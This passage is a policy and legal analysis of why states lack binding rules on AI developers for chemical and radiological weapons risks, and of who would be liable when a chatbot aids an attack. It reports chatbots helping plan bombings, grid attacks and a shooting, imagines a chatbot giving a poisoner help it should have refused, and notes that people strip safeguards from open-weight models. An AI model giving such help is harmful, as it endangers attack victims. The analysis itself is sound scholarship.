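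Companies see misuse first, and a government would have to read private conversations on a large scale to see the same things. Defenders of the present arrangement can point to this, and it is a strong argument for having specialists inside the companies. But it does not explain why the specialists' findings should stay there, and a company that spots a dangerous user can still tell the police.

A better argument for secrecy is that publishing a detailed report on which chemical questions a model answers well, or which tricks defeat its filters, would help attackers. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals and its journal left details out of their paper on toxic molecules for the same reason. But companies can avoid this danger by doing what Sofi wants and sending the results in confidence to people with the right expertise. Signatories of the European Code already send confidential reports to the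 AI Office.

Some outsiders can test the companies' models. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the US government's AI safety institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test major models before and after release, working with its British counterpart. Companies also hire private experts to attack their systems. These testers can find faults that employees missed, and they have less reason to play them down. But the agreements are voluntary, and a tester who finds that a model gives too much help with a chemical weapon can warn the company but cannot stop the release.

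## Why states have not agreed binding rules

Outside testers would have more influence over a release if an international agreement required developers to act on their findings. Governments have endorsed several AI agreements since 2023, including one treaty, but none requires developers to act on findings about chemical or radiological weapons. Diplomats and researchers have offered several reasons, including the rivalry between the United States and China, the secrecy of weapons tests, and voting rules that let one state block the rest.

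### What states have agreed on AI

The treaty, the Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention, requires states that ratify it to manage the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These could arguably include the risk of a chatbot helping a poisoner, since a chemical attack violates its victims' right to life. However, the convention applies in full only to public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. Governments must also address the risks from other companies, but each may choose its own measures. Press reports during the negotiations attributed this flexibility largely to American pressure.

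The convention also does not cover national defence, and a state need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It mostly exempts research on systems not yet available for use. If a company and a government nuclear agency tested an unreleased model for weapons knowledge, either the security exclusion or the research exemption might apply.

The G7, a group of large advanced economies, addressed the subject much more directly in October 2023 with its Hiroshima code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The first of the code's 11 actions is to identify and reduce risks before and after release. These include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, particularly the chance that AI will make it easier for non-state actors to develop or acquire weapons. A company that followed the code would therefore test for both chemical and radiological weapons risks. But the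 code is voluntary, and companies that choose to report on their progress write the reports themselves.

The declarations from the AI summits are also voluntary. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which singled out misuse in cybersecurity and biotechnology as especially worrying. The ministers' statement at Seoul in 2024 added chemical weapons, but China did not sign it. The United States and Britain declined to sign the statement from the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

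In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments meet with companies and researchers. The Assembly limited both to civilian uses of AI. The panel published its first findings in July 2026 in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The panel describes its mandate as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", so it can tell governments about a danger but not recommend a treaty. In the executive summary, it warns that novices may be able to misuse AI in fields such as cybersecurity, fraud and biotechnology, but does not mention chemical or radiological weapons. The Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's first meeting for the same month in Geneva. The Dialogue's main product is a non-binding summary by the co-chairs.

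| Agreement | Binding? | What it asks of AI companies | Weapons or fields it names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Yes, on states that ratify it | Whatever each state decides | None |
| G7 Hiroshima code (2023) | No | To test for and reduce risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | No | To take responsibility for safety | Biotechnology and cybersecurity |
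| Seoul ministers' statement (2024) | No | Nothing specific to weapons tests | Chemical and biological |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue (2025) | No | Nothing | Biotechnology, in the panel's summary |
| US–China dialogue (2026) | No | Nothing | None in the announcements |

The G7 code is evidence that governments did not overlook the problem. Three years ago, the seven governments agreed on what developers should look for, but they made the checks voluntary.

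### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China matter most because their companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, according to the UN panel. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com quotes both announcements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The quoted passages are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". The dialogue is meant to "exchange views on risks and benefits", and neither passage defines an incident.

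Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, around a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Before the meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, as reported in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The exchange could have covered tests for weapons knowledge, but it is unclear whether it took place. The main result Bessent announced afterwards was an understanding that humans must take part in any military decision that uses AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding.

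The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. According to *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (KJZZ, 2026), a report from the US broadcaster NPR, nobody has announced what the guardrails would look like or when the two governments would negotiate them.

The incident channel could be somewhat useful in a chemical case. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, divides possible incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. A chemical attack planned with a chatbot would fall into the second group. But Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, points out that each government would first need to require its large AI companies to report serious incidents. The American state laws would not make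 a company report a chemical plot it had blocked in time, so the US government might have nothing to pass on to China.

### Weapons bodies and AI bodies

One explanation for the lack of binding rules is that the institutions that deal with weapons have no authority over software, while those that deal with AI avoid weapons. Each group can therefore treat a commercial chatbot that advises a poisoner as the other's responsibility.

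The founding documents support this explanation well. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets the OPCW inspect chemicals but gives it no power over AI companies. The General Assembly limited its scientific panel and its Dialogue to non-military matters, and the Council of Europe's convention excludes defence. The Assembly's resolutions on AI in weapons concern armed forces.

However, governments set these mandates and can change them or interpret them generously. The OPCW set up a working group on AI without any change to its treaty, and nobody seriously objected. Some AI agreements also mention weapons, including the G7 code and the Seoul statement. The division of labour explains fairly well why no international secretariat has drafted a rule for AI developers, but not why member governments, which sit in both groups of institutions, have not asked one to.

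### Knowledge that medicine and industry also need

Chemical knowledge that could help a poisoner is also used to make drugs, pesticides and plastics, and radiation is used to treat cancer. Governments worry that a rule to stop AI systems giving dangerous answers would also block useful ones. They also tend to focus on the field's benefits, as the UN panel's summary does. It lists self-driving chemistry laboratories as a benefit because they have made the discovery of new materials more than ten times faster, but it does not discuss what else these laboratories could make.

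Developing countries also worry that controls justified by security may keep useful technology from them, a concern that China raised at the Security Council.

States have solved this problem before, which weakens this explanation. The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts toxic chemicals according to their intended purpose, so lawful chemistry can continue, though knowledge is harder to regulate this way than chemicals are.

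But a rule could require developers to test their models and report the results, as the European Union requires for the most capable ones. This would not forbid any knowledge, including what a cancer researcher needs. Dual use calls for care in deciding what a rule would make models refuse, but it is a poor reason to have no rule.

### Secrets and hazardous tests

Governments that sign an arms control treaty usually want a way to check that others are obeying it. For AI, checking could mean showing foreign officials how a model works, how a company protects it, and which questions about nerve agents it answers best. The first two are commercial secrets, and the third could help an attacker.

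Research on nuclear history gives this explanation some support. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look for lessons for AI in nuclear policy. In one of them, Jeffrey Ding studied American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety. He found that sharing the more complex safety technologies required close technical work and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Others point out that software is harder to detect than nuclear equipment. Triolo thinks the US–China channel will last only if the two sides can protect the information they exchange.

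Arms control also offers a precedent. In 2001, after six years of talks, the United States rejected a draft agreement to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no inspectors. The United States argued that the inspections would fail to catch cheats and would put military and commercial secrets at risk.

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that fear of exposing secrets need not prevent a binding agreement. Its inspectors work under detailed confidentiality rules, and a state can restrict what they see during a challenge inspection. Talks on AI have not reached the stage at which verification could make them fail. The same fear may well discourage governments from starting negotiations, but they have said little in public to confirm this.

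### Fear of losing ground

The United States has been much more open about its wish to stay ahead. In Shenzhen, Trump told leaders that his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and would not allow anything that might "control and stifle" the technology, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. He also said that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He announced joint guardrails a day later, so his position is less fixed than the speech suggests, but he has not proposed a binding agreement.

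At home, his administration has relied on a voluntary accord with AI companies. On 3 December they agreed on some deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company is to hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026 and have minimum standards for its internal controls a month later. The controls described so far are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, and the announced deadlines do not mention weapons.

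The European Union takes almost the opposite position. In September its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said in Dublin that "global rules are really needed here". She was speaking after Anthropic reported possible attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons. The dangers she named, as quoted by Axadle Times, were "cyber risks and bio risks". She pointed to the AI Act as a regional example but acknowledged that there is no global equivalent.

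China's public position sounds closer to the European one. Xi said in the summer that AI should be "always under human control" and called for more laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts his approach with Trump's at the Shenzhen talks. But calling for laws does not commit China to accepting foreign supervision. At the summit Xi urged leaders to deepen cooperation on AI but gave no details, and China's guidance on AI and chemical weapons is not binding. Neither he nor Virkkunen mentioned chemical or radiological weapons in these remarks.

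The actions of the two largest powers support the view that competition limits what they will accept. The UN panel cites estimates that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel in Washington that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Bessent said afterwards that keeping the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

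The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a US proposal after the Second World War to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz summarises, conclude that the Soviets saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. They expect rivals to be equally suspicious of any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. They contrast the plan with the later Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which became possible once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both saw an advantage in stopping more countries from getting nuclear weapons.

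The second half of the comparison is more encouraging for chemical and radiological weapons than Boudreaux's general conclusion about AI. Neither the United States nor China gains anything if a private person can make a nerve agent, and both have joined the treaties that require them to punish anyone who does. Tests and filters for weapons knowledge would also burden a leading developer much less than a pause in training. Trump objects to rules that would slow AI as a whole. Neither government appears to have explained why a narrow duty on weapons would do that, so this explanation rests partly on inference. Kyle Chan of Brookings nevertheless considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

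### Consensus and the talks on autonomous weapons

Many disarmament bodies act only by consensus, and in Geneva in November 2026 this let a few states control an AI agreement that most others wanted. The agreement concerned autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. States have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

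In the UN talks on killer robots, a group of government experts had already agreed on the elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be binding, according to *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. About 100 countries wanted such rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* (Khaama Press).

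The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. States agreed to "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years, and the expert group will recommend whether to make it binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* quotes campaigners who called this a "watered-down mandate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a significant achievement. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that she said a binding agreement was still possible. The UN Secretary-General had wanted one by the end of 2026.

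Consensus also gave opponents power over procedure. Diplomats said Russian objections to the rules of procedure led to the cancellation of some formal sessions, according to the Greek news report *ΟΗΕ: Συμφωνία για νέες συζητήσεις περί αυτόνομων όπλων εντός διετίας* (InfoCom, 2026). The conference failed to review how states were carrying out the existing convention.

But a consensus rule blocks a treaty only if some state objects. According to the same report, some observers and former military officers think states should be ready to negotiate elsewhere. Governments did this for landmines in the 1990s, and the resulting treaty binds only the countries that joined, which do not include the United States, Russia or China. A treaty on AI developers without the United States and China would miss nearly all the companies that matter, so abandoning consensus would achieve less for AI than it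 did for landmines.

The comparison with autonomous weapons is imperfect in other ways too:

- Armies want autonomous weapons, and some already use weapons with a degree of autonomy. No government openly wants strangers to get help with nerve agents or dirty bombs, so the military objection ought to be weaker.
- The Geneva talks concern what states may do themselves, whereas a rule on chatbots would mainly restrict private companies. Governments would have to pass it on through national law.
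- Autonomous weapons have a forum, a group of experts and an agreed list of elements. No government appears to have proposed binding duties on AI developers at the OPCW, so no other government has had anything to block.
- The Chemical Weapons Convention already bans the weapon that a chatbot might help someone make. Humanitarian law governs how armies use autonomous weapons, but no treaty bans them.

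Radiological weapons are a closer parallel to AI, because they have no general ban either. States negotiated one but did not finish it, partly because decisions required consensus.

### Pandemics first

When governments do talk about AI and weapons, they mostly talk about biological weapons. The Bletchley Declaration, the UN panel's summary and Virkkunen's remarks all mention biological risks but not chemical or radiological ones. The Straits Times' preview of the Shenzhen meeting listed bioweapons among the dangers that worry both Washington and Beijing. In September 2025 Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to use AI to verify the Biological Weapons Convention, but he made no similar offer for chemical weapons.

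The priority given to biological weapons is understandable, since a disease can spread. The UN panel describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need proof before they act but may get it too late. The dilemma is worse for chemical and radiological weapons, which researchers have studied much less than biological ones.

This lack of attention explains why so many documents omit chemical and radiological weapons, but it is not the main obstacle to binding rules. Pandemics have received much attention, yet there is still no binding international rule on AI and biological weapons.

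### Whether existing bans are enough

Some governments may believe they need no new rule. The United States and Russia have long argued that existing humanitarian law, which does apply to autonomous weapons, is enough to deal with them. Governments could easily make a similar argument about chemical weapons, since the Chemical Weapons Convention bans them however they are made.

Existing law does ban chemical weapons, but this is an incomplete reason to leave AI developers unregulated, because the ban sets no standard of care for companies with peaceful intentions. Governments have also seldom argued that the ban is sufficient for AI developers. Even India, which was guarded about the OPCW working group's recommendations, did not claim that the treaty was sufficient. The argument is very weak for radiological weapons, because no general ban covers them.

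### How the explanations compare

Fear of falling behind is the explanation with the best evidence. The US president has publicly opposed broad regulation, his government's policies on chips and company pledges are consistent with that position, and no agreement would achieve much without the United States. The main weakness of this explanation is that nobody has yet tested whether he would also reject a narrow rule on weapons.

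The second most important reason is that separate bodies handle weapons and AI, as their mandates show. This division explains why there is no draft of binding rules, or even an obvious place to discuss one. It matters less than competition because governments could end it if they wanted to.

The consensus rule is the third most important reason. It clearly weakened the outcome on autonomous weapons, but states have not yet had occasion to use it to block a rule on AI and chemical weapons. A negotiation on radiological weapons did fail under the consensus rule, so for those weapons it matters at least as much as the division between institutions.

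The focus on pandemics is as well documented as any of these explanations, but it explains less because it accounts for what the agreements mention, not why they are voluntary. Secrecy ranks next because the American decision of 2001 shows that it can end a negotiation, but the evidence on AI is mostly expert opinion. Dual use ranks lower still because the Chemical Weapons Convention overcame that problem and a duty to test would not restrict useful knowledge. The belief that existing bans are enough ranks last because few governments are on record as holding it about AI developers, and there is no general ban on radiological weapons.

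## Who is responsible when an AI system helps

There is no international standard of care for AI developers, so general law decides who is responsible when an AI system helps with a chemical or radiological attack. Criminal courts can punish people and companies, civil courts can make them pay compensation, and international law can hold a state responsible. Lawmakers and judges developed most of these rules for human helpers, and some fit chatbots poorly.

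An invented case helps to test them. A man in Britain wants to poison people in France for political reasons. Over several weeks he questions a chatbot, which gives him help it should have refused. An American company built the model. An Irish company offers it to chemistry students as a study aid and runs it on servers in Ireland. The Irish company's filter flags one of the man's conversations, but no employee reads it. The man carries out his attack in France, killing three people and injuring 27. Nobody at either company knows him or wishes anyone harm.

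### The user

The man has committed serious crimes under British and French law, and the chatbot's help gives him no defence. The Chemical Weapons Act 1996, which put the CWC into British law, makes it an offence to use, develop, produce or possess a chemical weapon. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment. The Act applies to British nationals abroad, so it covers the attack itself. French prosecutors could charge him with murder and terrorism and ask Britain to hand him over.

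British police can act before an attack because the Terrorism Act 2006 makes it an offence to prepare an act of terrorism, even if the person has not yet obtained any material. The Act also bans making or possessing a radioactive device for terrorism. Chat records can help prove intent. Prosecutors in Florida reviewed the ChatGPT logs of a man accused of a 2025 university shooting, according to CNA's *Family of Florida mass shooting victim sues OpenAI in US court* (2026).

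American law is similar. Section 229 of the federal criminal code forbids anyone to knowingly develop, produce, possess or use a chemical weapon (official text on govinfo). The Supreme Court held in *Bond v. United States* (2014), a case about a woman who had spread irritant chemicals to hurt a rival, that the law did not cover ordinary local poisonings, but it would probably cover an attack with 30 victims. Section 2332h covers devices meant to endanger life by releasing radiation (Counsel Stack's *Radiological dispersal devices*), and section 832 forbids people to develop or possess a radiological weapon without lawful authority (Counsel Stack's *18 U.S.C. § 832*).

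### Whether the companies are accomplices

A company that supplies a criminal is not automatically his accomplice. Under US federal law, an accomplice must intend to make the crime easier to commit, and English law has a similar test. Under French law, the helper must have acted knowingly. In a 2021 case about the cement company Lafarge's payments to armed groups in Syria, France's highest court confirmed that an accomplice to crimes against humanity need not share the attackers' aims. In the invented case, neither company would be an accomplice even under the French test, because nobody at either company knew what the man was planning.

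Some weapons laws have their own rules on helpers. Section 229 makes it a crime to "assist or induce, in any way" a chemical weapons offence and, unlike the CWC's ban on assistance, expressly requires the helper to act knowingly. Section 2332h has no similar rule about advice. Its list of forbidden acts concerns the radiological weapon or device itself, so prosecutors would have to use another law to charge someone who gave only information.

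One law that might apply is section 842(p), which Congress passed in 1999. It covers teaching people to make or use explosives or weapons of mass destruction, including chemical and radiological ones, and distributing information on the subject. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* divides it into two offences. The first requires that the person sharing the information intend someone to use it for a federal crime of violence. The second requires only that they know the particular recipient intends to use it that way.

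In December 2025, a federal appeals court upheld the knowledge offence in *United States v. Christopher Arthur*, in an opinion by Judge Agee (2025). Arthur sold manuals on improvised weapons and gave paid lessons. An FBI informant told Arthur that federal agents would probably return to the informant's house and that he wanted to be ready. Arthur then spent three hours teaching him to use explosives and other weapons against them. A judge sentenced Arthur to 25 years in prison, 20 of them for the teaching. The appeals court voted two to one to reject his claim that the law restricts too much free speech, reasoning that instruction of this kind is an integral part of the crime that follows.

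Prosecutors have seldom used section 842(p). A lawyer in Arthur's case acknowledged that the prosecution appeared to be one of the first under the knowledge offence. In an earlier prosecution under the intent offence, a judge refused to dismiss the charge in 2006 (Counsel Stack's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss Indictment*).

Agee also considers when the teacher must know of the planned crime. Suppose someone sends a book on bomb-making to ten people, and one of them later writes back that he plans to use it in an attack. The sender has not broken the law, because the teaching ended before he learned of the plan. A hosted chatbot differs from a book because every answer is a new act of distribution. If the Irish company had read the flagged conversation on Monday and let the chatbot keep answering on Tuesday, it would have known of the plan before the chatbot gave Tuesday's answers. No court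 appears to have applied section 842(p) to a chatbot, so this is only a likely reading.

Section 54 of Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to provide instruction in making or using chemical weapons or radioactive material, whether to one person or to the public. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the instructor knew about an attack. The accused has a defence if the instruction was wholly for a purpose other than helping terrorism. Once the accused produces some evidence of this, which a company selling a study aid could easily do, prosecutors must disprove it.

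The unread warning is the most damaging fact for the Irish company. American courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but only when a defendant believed that something was very probably true and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A manager's instruction never to open alerts about weapons might meet this test, but a backlog of several thousand alerts would not.

### Negligence and defective products

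Victims can seek compensation from a company without proving that it intended or knew about the attack. In a negligence claim, they must show that it failed to take reasonable care and that this caused their injuries.

It is getting harder for AI companies to argue that they could not foresee a stranger's crime. *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) reported in November that federal investigators posing as ordinary users got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan a bombing and an attack on the electrical grid. Planning a bombing differs from planning a poisoning, but a developer would now struggle to call this general kind of misuse unforeseeable.

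Causation is a bigger problem for the victims. They would have to show that the chatbot's help made a difference, and the companies would cite the trial by Gupta and colleagues, which found no material uplift for chemical plans. The companies could also cite a 1990s U.S. Department of Justice report to Congress, which found that anyone could easily get detailed weapons instructions from reference books and the internet. But the same report found circumstantial evidence that offenders in a number of cases had relied on such material, so public information can still contribute to a crime. A trial's average result also does not establish whether the chatbot helped one particular man. Logs showing that he was stuck for a week until the chatbot solved his problem would be better evidence than any such trial.

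The EU's revised Product Liability Directive may suit the victims better. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Victims must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their injury, but not that the company was careless. If technical complexity makes either point excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the victims show that it is likely. The Irish company could not reduce its liability by blaming the attacker, because the directive does not reduce a company's liability when a third person helped cause the harm. The American developer could also be liable, as the maker of a defective component.

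Both companies would reply that the dangerous thing was information, which the directive's preamble excludes from the definition of a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held, under the older directive, that inaccurate health advice did not make a printed newspaper a defective product. The victims could answer that they are complaining about the failed filter, which is software. This seems the better argument, at least if the company knew its filter was weak, but a court will have to settle it.

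### The lawsuits so far

The closest real cases concern guns. The family of one of the two people killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University is suing OpenAI for wrongful death, gross negligence, product liability and failure to warn. The family alleges that ChatGPT helped the accused man plan the shooting and encouraged his delusions (Gold, 2026, *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim's family alleges in new lawsuit*). OpenAI denies this and says ChatGPT gave factual answers available from many public sources.

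OpenAI's legal defence in the lawsuits over the FSU shooting would apply easily to a chemical weapons case. In October the company argued that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). It also argued that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). One victim's widow replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company (Capriel 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The suits were still at an early stage on 25 November, when OpenAI asked the court to dismiss amended versions of them (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

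Earlier rulings help both sides. In May 2025 another federal judge in Florida let a mother sue the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The Supreme Court, however, ruled in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by providing a service that Islamic State also used. In June 2025 it rejected Mexico's claim that American gun makers had aided illegal sales. A chatbot's maker is more exposed to liability than Twitter was, because a chatbot composes its answer for the person asking. But Agee notes that free speech law may sometimes prevent liability based only on foreseeing, or even knowing, that someone could misuse information.

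The suits over the February 2026 shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, have stronger evidence of knowledge. OpenAI's staff had flagged the shooter's account internally, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised in April for the company's failure to alert the authorities. The families allege that OpenAI knew about the plan eight months before the attack. Dupré (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, that thirty more suits had followed, bringing the total number of consumer harm suits against OpenAI to more than 50.

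Florida is also testing criminal law. In April, its attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened an investigation into whether OpenAI had aided and abetted the university shooting. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," he said (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *ChatGPT Allegedly Advised Florida Gunman Where and When to Shoot Last Year*). But a person who gave the same answers would be guilty only with the necessary state of mind, and the hardest part of such a case is proving that the company had it. Uthmeier also filed a civil suit on 1 June and later sought an order to restrict OpenAI's development work (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*).

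None of these cases concerns a chemical or radiological weapon. *Is ChatGPT to blame for doomsday dude building a bomb?* (Talker News, 2026) reports that another court heard in November that AI had encouraged a man described as a "doomsday prepper", who made an explosive device. The defendant appears to have been the man rather than an AI developer.

### Bills on liability

A recent Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), would protect developers of frontier models from liability for "critical harms". These include cases where a model causes or materially enables the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion in property damage, through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. To qualify, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, and must have published a safety protocol and a report on the model. A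 developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the EU's safety requirements or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models.

Strangely, the bill would give the American company in the invented case more protection if the attack did more damage. Because the attack killed or injured only 30 people, the company would get no protection and the victims could sue for negligence. If the attack had seriously injured 100 people, the company could have been immune from the same claim.

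OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it, as Fortune (2026) reported in April. Cesar Fernandez of Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That is an exaggeration, since reckless developers would remain liable, but the bill would remove the negligence claims that victims are most likely to bring. In a poll by the Secure AI Project, 90 per cent of people in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability, according to the group's Scott Wisor, quoted in Capitol Fax's *It’s just a bill* (2026). As he described it, the poll question did not include the bill's conditions for the exemption. The bill missed its last committee deadline and went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

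Other proposals would make it easier to hold companies responsible. In September, Uthmeier proposed criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots "engage in crimes" (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026) would let people sue AI developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings. In the US Senate, Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025 to create a similar right nationally. A narrower California law, in force since January 2026, stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. In February 2025, by contrast, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove.

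### The case with an open-weight model, and with an employee

The outcome depends heavily on how the help reached the man. The table compares the hosted chatbot with two variations.

| | Hosted chatbot | Open-weight model | Employee sends test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Criminal liability of the company that built the model | Unlikely without knowledge of the man's plan | Very unlikely | Possible for the employee, less likely for the company |
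| Claims for compensation | Possible, but causation is disputed | Weaker, and some publishers are exempt in the EU | Strongest, because the company controlled unpublished material |
| Who else may answer | The Irish company | Whoever removed the safeguards | Anyone who knowingly passed the data on |
| Main evidence | The Irish company's logs | The man's own computer | Messages and access records |

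Suppose first that the American company had published the model's weights, a stranger had removed the safeguards and posted the altered version, and the man had run it at home. The Irish company would not have been involved, so its logs and its warning would not exist.

The publisher is now in much the same position as the person who sent out the book. It finished distributing the model before it could have learned of the man's plan, and never dealt with him individually. Agee suggests that the knowledge offence applies only to teaching directed at specified people. The intent offence fits mass publication better, but the publisher did not want anyone to commit a violent crime. The stranger who removed the safeguards is a more plausible suspect, but people also do this to study a model or to stop it refusing innocent requests, so prosecutors would need evidence of a criminal purpose.

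Compensation is also harder to get. The EU directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, which probably protects a hobbyist who posts an altered model. A company that publishes weights to attract paying customers has a weaker claim to the exemption. Anyone who substantially modifies a product and supplies it commercially takes on a manufacturer's liability, and the Illinois design bill has a similar rule for companies that deploy AI. The original publisher would argue that its model was safe until someone changed it, and the victims would reply that the safeguards were defective from the start because others could easily remove them.

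In the other variation, the man never uses a model. Instead, an employee who tests what the American company's models know about chemical weapons sends him a file of graded test answers. Because one person chose to send him the file, prosecutors can consider what she knew and intended. If she knew what he wanted it for, she could be guilty of assisting him under section 229, and perhaps of the knowledge offence in section 842(p). If she thought he was a fellow researcher, she has committed neither offence, though she may have broken export rules by sending unpublished technical data abroad.

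American companies are generally liable for crimes that employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for the company's benefit. If an employee secretly leaked a file of dangerous information to a poisoner, the company would not benefit, so this rule would generally not make it liable. But a negligence claim would be strong if the company had let the employee copy the file without any check, because it had gathered the information itself and knew it was dangerous. The company could not argue that everything in the file was already public. An employee who handles the same file properly, to test a model or improve its safeguards, has no weapons purpose and commits no weapons offence.

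### The four states

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules on state responsibility in a set of articles in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat many of them as customary law, which binds all states. Under the articles, a state is responsible if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations.

What private people do is not normally attributable to their state unless they act on its instructions or under its direction or control, or use official powers given to them by law. The International Court of Justice applies the control test strictly. In 1986 it held that the United States had trained, armed and financed rebels in Nicaragua but was not responsible for all their abuses, because it had not effectively controlled the operations in which they occurred. Buying an AI company's products or testing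 its models gives a state much less control than the United States had over the rebels. The American company's conduct is therefore not attributable to the United States, nor is the man's attributable to Britain.

If the attacker worked for a foreign intelligence service, his state would have used a chemical weapon in breach of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Another state that gave it access to an AI model, knowing the model would be used for the attack, could share responsibility under the International Law Commission's article on aid or assistance.

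France has a better argument based on due diligence, a state's duty to take reasonable steps to stop private persons under its jurisdiction from causing certain harms. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the Court held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. The duty depends on what a government knew and what it could have done. Britain could be in breach if its police had ignored a warning about the man. Ireland could have acted against the chatbot service, and the United States against the developer, but neither government knew about this plot.

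France might argue that knowing about the general danger was enough. US government experts test leading models, so an official report that this model gave too much chemical help would be damaging evidence. That could make governments wary of testing, though a government that chose not to find out could also be criticized. A bigger weakness in France's argument is that states have not agreed which precautions are reasonable for AI. Few require developers to test models for chemical knowledge, so it is hard to argue that customary law already requires it.

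France would also need a court that could hear its case. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and under the CWC both must agree to go there. The nuclear terrorism convention, which would apply if the man had used a radioactive source, lets a state take a dispute to the Court, but it also lets states opt out of that provision, as the United States and China have.

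### Where nobody answers

American criminal law may not reach the companies even if prosecutors can prove knowledge. Section 229 applies to conduct in the United States, conduct abroad by US citizens, and attacks on US citizens or government property, according to a summary in PolicyRisk's *Title 18, Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. The man was British, his victims were in France and the answers came from Ireland, so prosecutors would have to rely on what the developer did in the United States. They would face a further obstacle under Section 842(p), because an attack in France with no American victims may not count as a federal crime of violence. The British Act covers acts abroad only when British nationals or companies commit them. France has the clearest right to prosecute, but it could not extradite a company and would need American and Irish help to get evidence.

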